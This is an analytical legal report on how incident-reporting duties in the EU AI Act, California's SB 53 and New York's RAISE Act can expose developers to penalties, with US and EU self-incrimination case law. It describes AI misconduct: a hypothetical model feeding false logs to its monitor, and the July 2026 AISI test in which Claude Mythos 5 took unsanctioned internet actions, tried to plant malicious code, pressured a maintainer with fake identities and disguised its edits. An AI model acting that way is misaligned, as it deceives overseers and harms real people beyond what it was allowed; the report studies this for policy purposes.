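# Self-incrimination exposure in frontier AI incident reporting laws

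## The reporting laws and the ways a law can treat a report

Self-incrimination exposure is the risk that an authority will use a legally required report to penalize the party that filed it. Companies that must report their own accidents to the government already face this risk, and developers of the most capable AI models now do too. The European Union, California and New York have each passed laws requiring these developers to file incident reports, which notify a public authority of harmful or dangerous events. The same laws set fines for developers that break safety rules, and a truthful report can contain evidence of a violation.

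Suppose a developer has published a promise that outside experts will test each new model before the company's staff use it widely, but it skips the test for one model to meet a deadline. Two months later, its engineers discover that this model, while working on the company's code, has been sending false logs to the software that monitors it. Nobody is hurt, but the deception shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, classifies this as a "critical safety incident" and requires the developer to report it to the state. An honest account of how it happened includes the skipped test. SB 53 also requires large developers to keep their published safety promises, with a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking them, so the report may help the state prove its case against the developer.

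### The four instruments

Two of the reporting duties come from the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that the EU amended in July 2026. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as systems that screen job applicants or serve as safety components of medical devices. They must report a "serious incident", which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

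- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Article 55 also allows these providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance (both provisions are reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). The Commission published the code in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a provider may show compliance by other means. Providers can be fined for breaching the Act, but not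 for breaching the code itself.

The California and New York laws are similar. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gave the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, its present form, and it repeats California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word. Both laws require every "frontier developer" to report these incidents, meaning any developer that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main penalties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose corporate group had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they manage catastrophic risk.

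| Instrument | Who must report | To whom | Who enforces | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority; the AI Office for most systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model | The same authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breach of a provider's main duties | August 2, 2026, but most high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
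| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c), with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The Commission, through the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California Office of Emergency Services | California Attorney General | $1 million per violation, large frontier developers only | January 1, 2026 |
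| RAISE Act | Frontier developers | An office within the New York Department of Financial Services | New York Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one, large frontier developers only | January 1, 2027 |

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not postpone Article 73 itself, but they did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that those rules start on December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Until then, the Article 73 reporting duty seems to apply to few systems, if any. The power to fine providers of general-purpose models has been in force since August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, which adds that providers of models already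 on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

The maximum penalties differ widely. The European maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million. If a report on a high-risk system revealed a practice the AI Act bans, the maximum would rise to €35 million or 7% of turnover. New York's maximums were once far higher than California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that the legislature cut them from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

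### Incident, underlying violation and failure to report

The incident, the underlying violation and a failure to report are distinct. In the opening case, the incident is the model's deception and the underlying violation is the missing test. Failing to report would be a further breach, which the developer has not yet committed.

An incident need not be a violation. California and New York define a critical safety incident by what happened, and the definition contains no element of fault. It covers four events:

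- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, broadly one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, materializes and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

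An incident can happen without a breach of the developer's framework, since a thief could defeat security that met every promise in it. *Recital 115* of the AI Act also allows for this possibility when it refers to a model causing a serious incident "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks". In the opening case, skipping the test would have broken the developer's framework even if the model had behaved perfectly, and there would have been no incident to report.

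One part of the European definition blurs this line. It counts a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, so a provider cannot report one without saying that somebody broke the law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) limits the clause to infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, and gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. In such cases, the lawbreaker may be the employer that used the system, and the breach may fall under discrimination law rather than the AI Act.

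Reports of malfunctions can come close to the same thing. Under the draft guidance, a system malfunctions if it falls short of the performance that the provider stated in its technical documentation. The shortfall may mean that the documentation was wrong from the start, which would be the provider's responsibility, or that it was accurate until conditions changed.

Failure to report is a violation even if the developer broke no other rule. SB 53 penalizes it under the same clause as breaking one's own framework and making certain false or misleading statements, with a cap of $1 million per violation. A large developer that fails to report the deceptive model in order to hide the missing test therefore commits a second violation, and possibly a third if it misleads anyone about its compliance. Under Article 73, the penalty depends on who enforces it. Article 73 is not on the list of breaches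 that carry the 3% fine, so the penalty for not reporting is largely left to each member state's rules. Where the AI Office enforces the Act, the amended version extends the 3% ceiling to any infringement.

A rule that excuses a late or incomplete report does not protect the developer from liability for the missing test. Even if a rule protects what the developer reports about that test, the developer may still be penalized for filing nothing.

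### From secrecy to immunity

A law can protect a report by doing anything from keeping it confidential to excusing any violation it reveals. The table below lists these protections from weakest to strongest and shows how each would apply to the opening case.

| Form of protection | What it does | What the enforcer may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Public-records exemption | The public cannot obtain the report through freedom-of-information law | Read the report, investigate and use it to seek a full penalty |
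| No-admission statement | Filing the report does not concede fault | Use every fact in the report to prove that the developer skipped the test |
| Penalty mitigation | A violator who reported or cooperated gets a lower penalty | Prove the violation from the report and impose a reduced fine |
| Use immunity | The report itself may not serve as evidence against the reporter | Follow the report to the company's testing records and use those |
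| Derivative-use immunity | Evidence found by following up the report is barred as well | Seek a penalty on evidence from an independent source |
| Full immunity from penalty | The reported violation carries no penalty, whatever the evidence | Order the developer to fix the problem, and penalize other violations |

Both American laws contain one of the weaker forms, a public-records exemption. California's legislature justified its exemption on the grounds that publicity could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a reason to keep reports from outsiders, but not to limit what the Attorney General may do with them. Another weaker form is the no-admission statement. The law firm network act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission does not treat reporting a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing. Such a statement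 stops an enforcer from arguing that the developer must be at fault because it filed, but it does not restrict how the enforcer uses the contents of the filing.

The AI Act's rules on fines for high-risk systems allow for penalty mitigation. Authorities consider, as appropriate, the operator's cooperation and whether it "notified the infringement", but there is no fixed discount. The distinction between an incident and a violation matters here because a provider that reports the incident but leaves out the safety step it skipped has arguably not notified the infringement.

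An example shows how the three immunities differ. Suppose the report gives the date on which the untested model went into use. An investigator who reads it demands the company's testing records for that month and finds them empty. Use immunity keeps the report out of the case but allows the records as evidence. Derivative-use immunity excludes the records too, because the report led the investigator to them. Suppose also that a safety engineer at the company had separately told the Attorney General about the missing test, a disclosure that SB 53 protects from retaliation. Derivative-use immunity does not block the engineer's evidence, because it did not come from the report. Full immunity makes that evidence irrelevant, because it rules out any penalty, however strong the proof.

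The ranking is based on how much each rule restricts the enforcer, and a developer might rank them differently. If the Attorney General already has the engineer's testimony, use immunity helps the company very little, while penalty mitigation would still lower the fine. Protection also depends on whom the rule binds, because another authority or a private claimant may still be free to use the same report.

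### Learning and accountability

Governments collect incident reports for two purposes, learning and accountability. An authority that sees many incidents can spot a pattern, warn other developers and correct its own rules. To support this kind of learning, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University proposes a standard set of components for AI incident reports, with lessons from transportation, healthcare and cybersecurity, so that people have consistent data to track and study what goes wrong. For accountability, a report helps an authority establish who was responsible and make that party answer for it.

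The reporting laws aim at both early warning and accountability. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 lists an early warning system for harmful patterns as its first objective and "clear accountability for providers" as its second. California's findings describe incident reports mainly as a way for the government to monitor and respond to emerging risks, though they also count accountability among the benefits of greater transparency.

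The two purposes conflict over what a report should contain. Someone trying to learn from the opening case wants to know that the developer skipped the test and, above all, why. "We were late for the launch" is the most useful sentence in the report for that reader, because other developers face launch dates too. It is also the most useful to a prosecutor, because it supplies a motive along with the violation, so the developer's lawyers have a strong reason to cut it. The European code asks signatories for this kind of detail, including a root cause analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

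A penalty also requires a named defendant, while learning from reports can often be done without names. Both American laws require annual public-sector summaries with anonymized and aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

A reporting system with no penalty for failing to report depends on goodwill, and the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to report. Generous immunity could also discourage testing. If filing a report wiped out the violation, a developer could skip the test, wait to see whether anything went wrong, and file only if it did. The promise to test would then be worth much less, and there would probably be more incidents.

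Official responses to a report don't always involve punishment. The European Commission's *Article 73* text says a market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a notification, a deadline meant to stop the harm quickly. An authority can order a fix without proving fault or imposing a fine. A legislature could therefore bar the use of a report in penalty proceedings and still let a safety regulator act on it the same day. This is easier to arrange where one body receives reports and another seeks penalties, as in California and New York, but the separation protects a developer only as far as the law restricts what the two bodies share.

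## What a developer must disclose and how it can reveal a violation

A developer has nothing to report until an event meets a legal definition, and the American definition is narrow. Three of the four events that California and New York list count only if they cause harm, so a developer that loses its model's weights to a thief may have no duty to report the theft. The clause on catastrophic risk has further limits. The California Legislature tied that term to a single incident in which a model does at least one of the following:

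- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the list.

Only the deception clause can apply when no harm has occurred, and it requires that the episode demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgment about its own product. If it finds a material increase, its report may contradict its published risk assessments. If it considers the increase immaterial, it files nothing, and the state may never learn that the question arose.

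The European definition of a serious incident covers much smaller harms. A single death qualifies, and under the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, so does a single illness that puts someone in the hospital. The system can also cause the harm indirectly, as when it misreads a medical image and a physician then chooses the wrong treatment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in the definition vague or undefined, and industry has criticized the resulting confusion. The draft guidance clarifies some of these terms. For example, it treats property damage as serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose and the loss is at least 5% of the purchase price.

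The draft guidance also excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use. The reporting duty covers only the system's intended purpose and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A provider that reports an incident therefore treats the use as one it intended or should have foreseen, and may find it harder to blame the user later. However, the draft form disclaims any conclusion about what caused the harm.

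The fundamental-rights clause creates the most direct exposure because the reportable event is itself an infringement of law. In another of the Commission's examples, a credit-scoring system excludes people who live in certain neighborhoods. The provider can then argue only that the lender committed the infringement.

### What goes into each report

Both American laws prescribe a reporting mechanism with four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. In the case of the skipped test, the developer could truthfully write that on March 3 a model working on the company's code sent false logs to the company's monitoring software. The developer could probably leave out the skipped test, because the state form requires only a description of the incident and none of the four items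 concerns causes.

However, the developer can do little more than omit information. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If the report falsely claimed that the model had passed all its planned tests, that would be a separate violation.

European reports are much fuller. Measure 9.2 of Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists nine items, and signatories put seven of them in an initial report:

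- the start and end dates of the incident;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events that led to it;
- the model involved;
- a description of the available material on the model's involvement;
- what the signatory has done or intends to do in response;
- anything it recommends that the authorities do.

The final report adds a root cause analysis, which covers the model's inputs and outputs and "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". It also adds any patterns from the signatory's monitoring that seem connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. The code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories report to the best of their knowledge and must record which information they do not yet have.

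According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the Commission issued a form for reporting these incidents on November 4, 2025. act legal points out that the form has no field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final. An official who later compares two versions could mistake an early, incomplete account for the developer's settled position.

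The skipped-test case would probably not count as a serious incident in Europe, because the false logs hurt nobody. But suppose the false logs had led to a faulty update reaching a hospital, and a patient had died. The company's lawyers might try to keep the missing test out of the root cause analysis by arguing that it did not help produce the model's outputs, and that it was a lapse in risk assessment, which the code's glossary defines separately from mitigation. They would have more trouble keeping it out of the chain of events, which includes whatever "directly or indirectly" led to the death. The company would have to describe that chain in its initial report, due within 10 days.

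For high-risk systems, the Commission's draft form is the *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*. The provider describes what went wrong, the effects and the likely causes, and then gives its view of the root causes in a final report. It must also state whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is still adequate. Finally, it lists the other laws under which it has already reported the incident, so the authority knows where to find a second account to compare with the first.

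Even the fields about repairs can reveal a violation. Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that may affect later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance lists software updates to the components involved and changes to log files as examples. A provider that patched its system overnight and reported a week later may reveal a breach of this rule when it fills in the field for remedial actions. It may have had a good reason for the patch, such as preventing a second injury.

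### Which fields reveal most

The table ranks the main fields by how likely they are to reveal an underlying violation. The order is a judgment based on what each field requires, and it could differ for a particular incident.

| Rank | Field | Where it appears | What it may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classification as a fundamental-rights infringement | Draft Article 73 form | That somebody broke EU law, though not necessarily the provider |
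| 2 | Root causes, including failed safeguards | Code; draft Article 73 form | A safety measure that the developer omitted or applied badly |
| 3 | Chain of events | Code | Decisions that preceded the incident, such as a launch without a test |
| 4 | Near-miss patterns | Code | Earlier warnings that the developer did not act on |
| 5 | Whether the risk assessment is still adequate | Draft Article 73 form | A gap in the assessment, perhaps from the start |
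| 6 | Response and remedial actions | Code; draft Article 73 form | A protection that was missing before, or a change made too early |
| 7 | Reasons the event qualifies | California; New York | That controls failed and catastrophic risk rose |
| 8 | Short statement and internal-use answer | California; New York | Which parts of the developer's framework to check |

Near misses are among the most revealing disclosures because they can indicate what the developer knew. Under Measure 1.3 of the code, signatories must reassess their safety framework if near misses are likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable. A report that lists five near misses over the past year therefore raises the question of whether the signatory reassessed its framework after any of them, a question that an account of the final incident alone would not raise.

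An answer that the risk assessment is no longer adequate does not by itself show a violation, because the assessment may have been sound until the incident exposed a danger that nobody could have predicted. Root causes are also ambiguous, because a safeguard can fail even when the developer kept its promises. A detailed report can help the developer by showing that it kept its promises and that the cause lay elsewhere, but the four state items leave little room for such a defense.

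Even a short report gives an investigator a place to start. The follow-up questions closely match the European items: when staff first saw the false logs, whether there had been earlier warnings, which promises in the developer's public framework applied, and whether outside experts had tested the model. Large frontier developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. If the developer confirms that an incident involved internal use, officials know to read those summaries next. A summary that described the outside test as complete would be far more damaging than anything in the incident report.

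Neither state's reporting process includes these questions. The California Legislature directed the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports but set no procedure for requesting more detail. A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report, and New York has the same rule. However, the New York State Senate authorized the receiving office to consider further reporting requirements, including for "post-critical safety incident information", so New York could require a root cause analysis by regulation.

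The European code requires signatories to update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days after resolving the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has adopted corrective measures, so the deadline for the final report depends partly on when the signatory acts. The signatory must keep the relevant documentation for at least five years. It must also track key decisions about systemic risk, so that it can show the AI Office on request that it follows the code. The most revealing document may be the framework assessment, which a serious incident can trigger. In it, the signatory records "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence" to its own framework since the last assessment. In the skipped-test case, the signatory would have to record both the missing test and the launch deadline that explains it.

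### Deadlines and late reports

The laws set very different deadlines, and they start the clock at different moments.

| Regime | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California | The developer discovers the critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours |
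| Code of practice | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm or a fundamental-rights infringement |
| Article 73, under the draft guidance | The provider becomes aware of the serious incident | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents |

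A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states. In California and New York, a developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The dates a developer must disclose in an incident report can show that it filed late. The *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date and time of its detection, the date on which the company knew it was reportable, and the date of submission. Suppose a provider detects a serious injury on March 1, concludes on March 12 that it must report, and files on March 20. The report meets the 15-day limit if the count starts on March 12, since only eight days have passed, but is late if it starts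 on March 1, 19 days before filing. The provider has given the authority every date it needs to argue that the count started on March 1, and has affirmed that the information is correct to the best of its knowledge.

The state form is less revealing because it includes the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, so a long gap between the incident and the filing does not prove that the developer filed late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides an example. After searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In August 2026, it identified a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. If that case had been reportable in California, the form would have shown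 a gap of about seven months, but the 15-day filing period would have started only at discovery.

It can be hard to say when a company discovers something that has been in its own files for months. New York's test is stricter than California's because the 72 hours begin once the developer has learned facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so it cannot postpone the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. Even under New York's test, a developer probably has not learned facts that appear only in transcripts no one has read. An unopened alert from an automated monitor is a harder case, and neither statute addresses it.

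Reporting deadlines that start when a developer learns of an incident also favor developers that do not look hard for incidents, though the laws counter this to some extent. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, and to follow those procedures. Under Measure 9.1 of the code, signatories check outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases, and help users and other companies report incidents to them. A developer that neglected these searches might meet the reporting deadline and still be in violation for failing to search.

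A developer that has missed a deadline has no safe option, because staying silent breaks the law further and filing documents the delay. SB 53 penalizes a large frontier developer that "fails to report an incident as required", which seems to include one that files on day 16. Filing early avoids this problem, but the developer must then describe events that it does not yet understand. A company that tells New York after 72 hours that its safeguards held may have to say the opposite a month later. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should protect an honest mistake, though the company may have to prove that the mistake was honest.

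The draft Article 73 form makes early filing somewhat safer. A provider can submit an incomplete initial report. If its investigation then shows that the event was not a serious incident, it can close the file as "non-reportable" and explain why.

### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

A 2026 case shows how much the definitions leave out. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, asked AI agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

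In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer caught the code and rejected it. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards, as was standard in its cyber tests. Its investigation found no real-world harm.

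In its October account, AISI (2026) calls this "a serious incident" in the everyday sense, which does not settle whether any of the reporting laws would have required Anthropic to file a report. The answers below are analysis, not the findings of an authority, and they assume that each law covers the company and the model.

California's SB 53 probably would not have required Anthropic to report this incident. Nobody died or was injured, nobody took the model's weights, and no catastrophe occurred, so only the deception clause could apply. That clause covers deception of the frontier developer that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, but this agent deceived outside software maintainers during a test run by AISI. SB 53 also excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but Anthropic might not have been able to rely on that exclusion, because AISI designed the test to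 measure hacking ability and reports that nobody instructed the agent to deceive.

The same reasoning applies in New York, where the reporting duty had not yet begun in any case.

A successful attack might not have changed these answers. Suppose the maintainer had approved the code and it had done $100 million in damage to other companies' systems without injuring anyone. On the most natural reading, that falls short of the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk, so neither state would have required a report. The European definition would probably have covered the attack as serious harm to property.

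The European duty for general-purpose models comes closer to covering what happened, but it probably does not apply either. The Act's definition requires one of four harmful results, and AISI found only limited real-world effects in contained circumstances. The code of practice makes the question less clear, because its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". Such breaches are not among the Act's four results, so one could argue that the drafters meant them to be reportable in themselves. However, the code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, and the main attack failed. Article 73 does not apply, because an agent that attempts a hacking challenge is not one of the high-risk systems the Act lists.

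If a European report had been due, its root cause analysis would have been difficult to write. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation for AISI. They found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. These findings would raise doubts about Anthropic's training and safeguards. Other causes lay with AISI, which had misconfigured the task in some runs and had no monitoring built to watch the agents in real time. Anthropic would have had reason to include both kinds of cause, since AISI's errors reduce Anthropic's share of the responsibility. AISI published this research 87 days after discovering the incident, long after any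 initial report would have been due.

AISI and Anthropic published their accounts anyway. In August, the cybersecurity news site The Record reported that these and similar disclosures had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards across the industry.

The July runs could still end up in a mandatory report. They fit the code's definition of a near miss, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. If a signatory's model later caused serious harm through a similar attack, the signatory would have to report any connected pattern of near misses that its monitoring had detected. The AI Office could then ask what the signatory had changed since July 2026.

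## Whether a developer can refuse to report by claiming a right against self-incrimination

A developer that expects its report to prove a violation might refuse to file it by claiming a right not to incriminate itself. This would almost certainly fail in the United States, where companies have no such right. Companies in the European Union have a narrow one, which may allow a developer to leave out parts of a root cause analysis but does not excuse it from reporting.

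### Companies in the United States

The Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination in the US Constitution bars the government from forcing people to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations cannot claim this privilege. Hale, a corporate officer, had been ordered to testify and produce company records. He already had personal immunity from prosecution, so he tried to claim the privilege on the corporation's behalf. The Court replied that a corporation is "a creature of the State" with limited powers, and that the state may inspect its books to oversee it.

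The rule now covers nearly every kind of organization. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Braswell v. United States* (1988) recounts how the rule was extended to labor unions in 1944 and to a three-person law partnership in 1974. A brief by the U.S. Department of Justice (2019) describes a district court's ruling that limited liability companies have no privilege either, so a developer would not gain the privilege by choosing that form.

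Another obstacle is that the privilege protects people against criminal liability, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose civil penalties, and only on developers. Someone whose only risk was a civil fine could not claim the privilege.

### Engineers and officers

The people who work for a developer have the privilege, but they cannot use it to withhold the company's records. Randy Braswell ran his business through two Mississippi corporations, and a federal grand jury ordered him to hand over their books. He argued that doing so would be testimony, because it would confirm that the records existed, that he had them and that they were genuine. The Supreme Court had accepted this argument from a sole proprietor in 1984. It rejected Braswell's claim by five votes to four because he held the records as the companies' agent, so his claim would amount to a claim by the company, which has no privilege.

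The majority did bar prosecutors from telling a jury that Braswell personally delivered the records. Prosecutors may still say that the company produced them, and the jury may infer that a prominent officer knew what was in them. Justice Kennedy objected in dissent that the ruling forces people to incriminate themselves even when they are the target of the investigation.

Suppose the engineer responsible for the skipped test forged a certificate for it, and the company used the certificate to win a government contract. The engineer might fear prosecution for fraud, but would still have to hand over the certificate if a grand jury demanded the company's testing files.

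Someone who keeps an organization's records must produce them but, as the Supreme Court explained in *Braswell*, need not "condemn himself by his own oral testimony". In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), a union official told a grand jury that he did not have the union's books and refused to say where they were. The Court reversed his punishment for contempt. The engineer could therefore refuse to tell the Attorney General's investigators how the certificate came to exist.

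An incident report is a company document, but its author writes it after the event, much as a witness gives an account. In a 1911 railroad case, the Supreme Court held that when a regulator requires reports of corporate action, officers "are bound by the corporate obligation" and cannot claim a personal privilege to avoid it. That holding supports the government's position. *Curcio* supports the engineer's, because the engineer would be describing their own conduct in their own words.

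A company has no privilege against self-incrimination, and an engineer's privilege does not excuse it from reporting. If writing the report could incriminate the engineer, the company must find another way to comply, such as having someone else write it. The Fifth Amendment restrains only the government, so a private employer can ordinarily require the engineer to explain what happened and include the answer in its filing.

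### Reporting duties that fall on individuals

Frontier developers are companies, so the American cases on individuals will probably never decide whether a developer must report. The cases are still useful because they deal with standing duties, which apply before any investigation begins, and because they show which features of a reporting law worry judges.

In the earliest of these cases, *United States v. Sullivan* (1927), a bootlegger had filed no tax return because it would have revealed illegal income. The Supreme Court held that he had to file, but suggested that he could have objected to particular questions on the form.

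The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Shapiro v. United States* (1948). Wartime price controls required a fruit and produce wholesaler to keep his usual sales records. The price agency demanded them, and the government prosecuted him for breaking the controls. The Court held that he had no privilege in records that a valid regulation required him to keep. It cited a leading evidence treatise's explanation that the state had required the records before any crime, so a trader who later recorded an illegal sale had chosen to create the evidence. Justice Frankfurter warned in dissent that Congress could now remove Fifth Amendment protection from almost any business record by requiring people to keep it.

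Twenty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marchetti v. United States* (1968) set limits on this "required records" rule. Federal law required anyone who accepted bets for a living to register with the tax authorities and pay $50 a year. Gambling was illegal almost everywhere, and tax offices had to give prosecutors a list of those who had paid. The Court found that the case differed from *Shapiro* in three ways:

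- Marchetti had to supply new information, while the wholesaler had to produce records of a kind he customarily kept.
- The information had no "public aspects", and the government could not make it public simply by demanding it.
- The law was directed at a group "inherently suspect of criminal activities", while price control was an essentially regulatory field.

The U.S. Supreme Court left the registration law in place but held that the government could not punish people for failing to register if they properly claimed the privilege. The government had proposed a compromise under which gamblers would register and prosecutors would not use the information. The Court called the idea attractive but declined to impose it, because Congress had wanted prosecutors to have the information and only Congress could change that.

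An incident report fits the required-records rule poorly, because a developer customarily keeps system logs but writes an account of a critical safety incident only because the law requires one. In the companion case *Grosso v. United States* (reproduced by FindLaw), the government could have argued that a gambler's monthly tax form summarized his daily records, but the Court doubted that even the daily records were of a kind he customarily kept.

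The hit-and-run case, *California v. Byers* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1971), is closer to incident reporting. California required drivers in accidents that damaged property to stop and give their names and addresses. The state charged Byers with passing another car unsafely and with failing to stop after the accident that followed. Both sides agreed that the illegal pass had caused the accident, so his name would have led the police to the right suspect. California's highest court upheld the duty to stop only on the condition that prosecutors not use what a driver disclosed or any evidence derived from it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not require this condition.

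The justices in the majority disagreed about the reason. Four of them stressed that the law applied to the public at large, that being in an accident is not a crime, and that a name and address are neutral facts. Justice Harlan, who supplied the fifth vote, thought they understated the danger, because Byers had faced a real risk of incriminating himself. He instead weighed the government's noncriminal purpose, its need for self-reporting and the nature of the disclosures. The law required drivers to reveal little, and the state still had to prove its main case through its own investigation.

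The gambling law had focused on crime through the event that triggered the duty, since only gamblers had to register. Harlan warned that a state could achieve the same focus by requiring sufficiently detailed reports of an innocent event, such as an accident. Courts therefore had to consider "the level of detail required" as well as the trigger.

If an individual owned a frontier model outright and had to report the false logs to California, the duty would probably pass Harlan's test. The trigger contains no element of fault, and officials could hardly learn of the incident any other way, because it happened inside the developer's own systems. The state form requires little more than a description of what happened and why it qualifies. The four other justices' point about the public at large would not help the state, since very few people develop frontier models. A New York regulation that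 required a full root cause analysis would be harder to defend, because the owner would have to do much of the investigator's work.

Companies cannot make even this argument, so in American law any limit on the use of a developer's report would have to come from a legislature. For example, the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Byers* that California restricts the use of the reports drivers must file after accidents causing injury or death.

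### Companies in the European Union

European judges developed the law on self-incrimination by companies in competition cases, where the European Commission investigates a suspected cartel and can demand information from its members. The European Court of Justice (1989) set the main rule in two judgments with the same reasoning, *Orkem* and *Solvay*. A company must give the Commission the facts it knows and the documents it has, even if they help to prove an infringement. But the Commission may not compel "answers which might involve an admission" of an infringement that the Commission has to prove.

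The Court based this limit on the rights of the defense, after finding that companies had no general right to withhold evidence against themselves in competition cases. It objected, for example, to a question requiring details of every step the company had considered or taken to support price initiatives. According to the case digest *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, the Court regarded such questions as an attempt to make Orkem admit it had fixed prices.

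The Court of First Instance's *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001) shows how fine the line can be. The Commission suspected that European and Japanese makers of steel tubes had used a series of meetings to fix prices, and it sent one of them four sets of questions. The court, now called the General Court, sorted them as follows:

| What the Commission asked for | Did the company have to answer? |
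|---|---|
| Dates and places of the meetings, and the firms that attended | Yes |
| Names of the company's representatives, with their travel documents | Yes |
| Invitations, agendas, minutes and internal memoranda | Yes |
| The purpose of any meeting for which it had no documents, and the decisions taken there | No |
| How several older agreements related to the meetings and influenced the decisions taken there | No |

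The questions about purpose could have forced the company to admit that it had joined a cartel. The question about older agreements was unlawful because it required the company to give "its assessment of the nature of those decisions". The court allowed the factual questions partly because the company could argue later that the facts had an innocent meaning.

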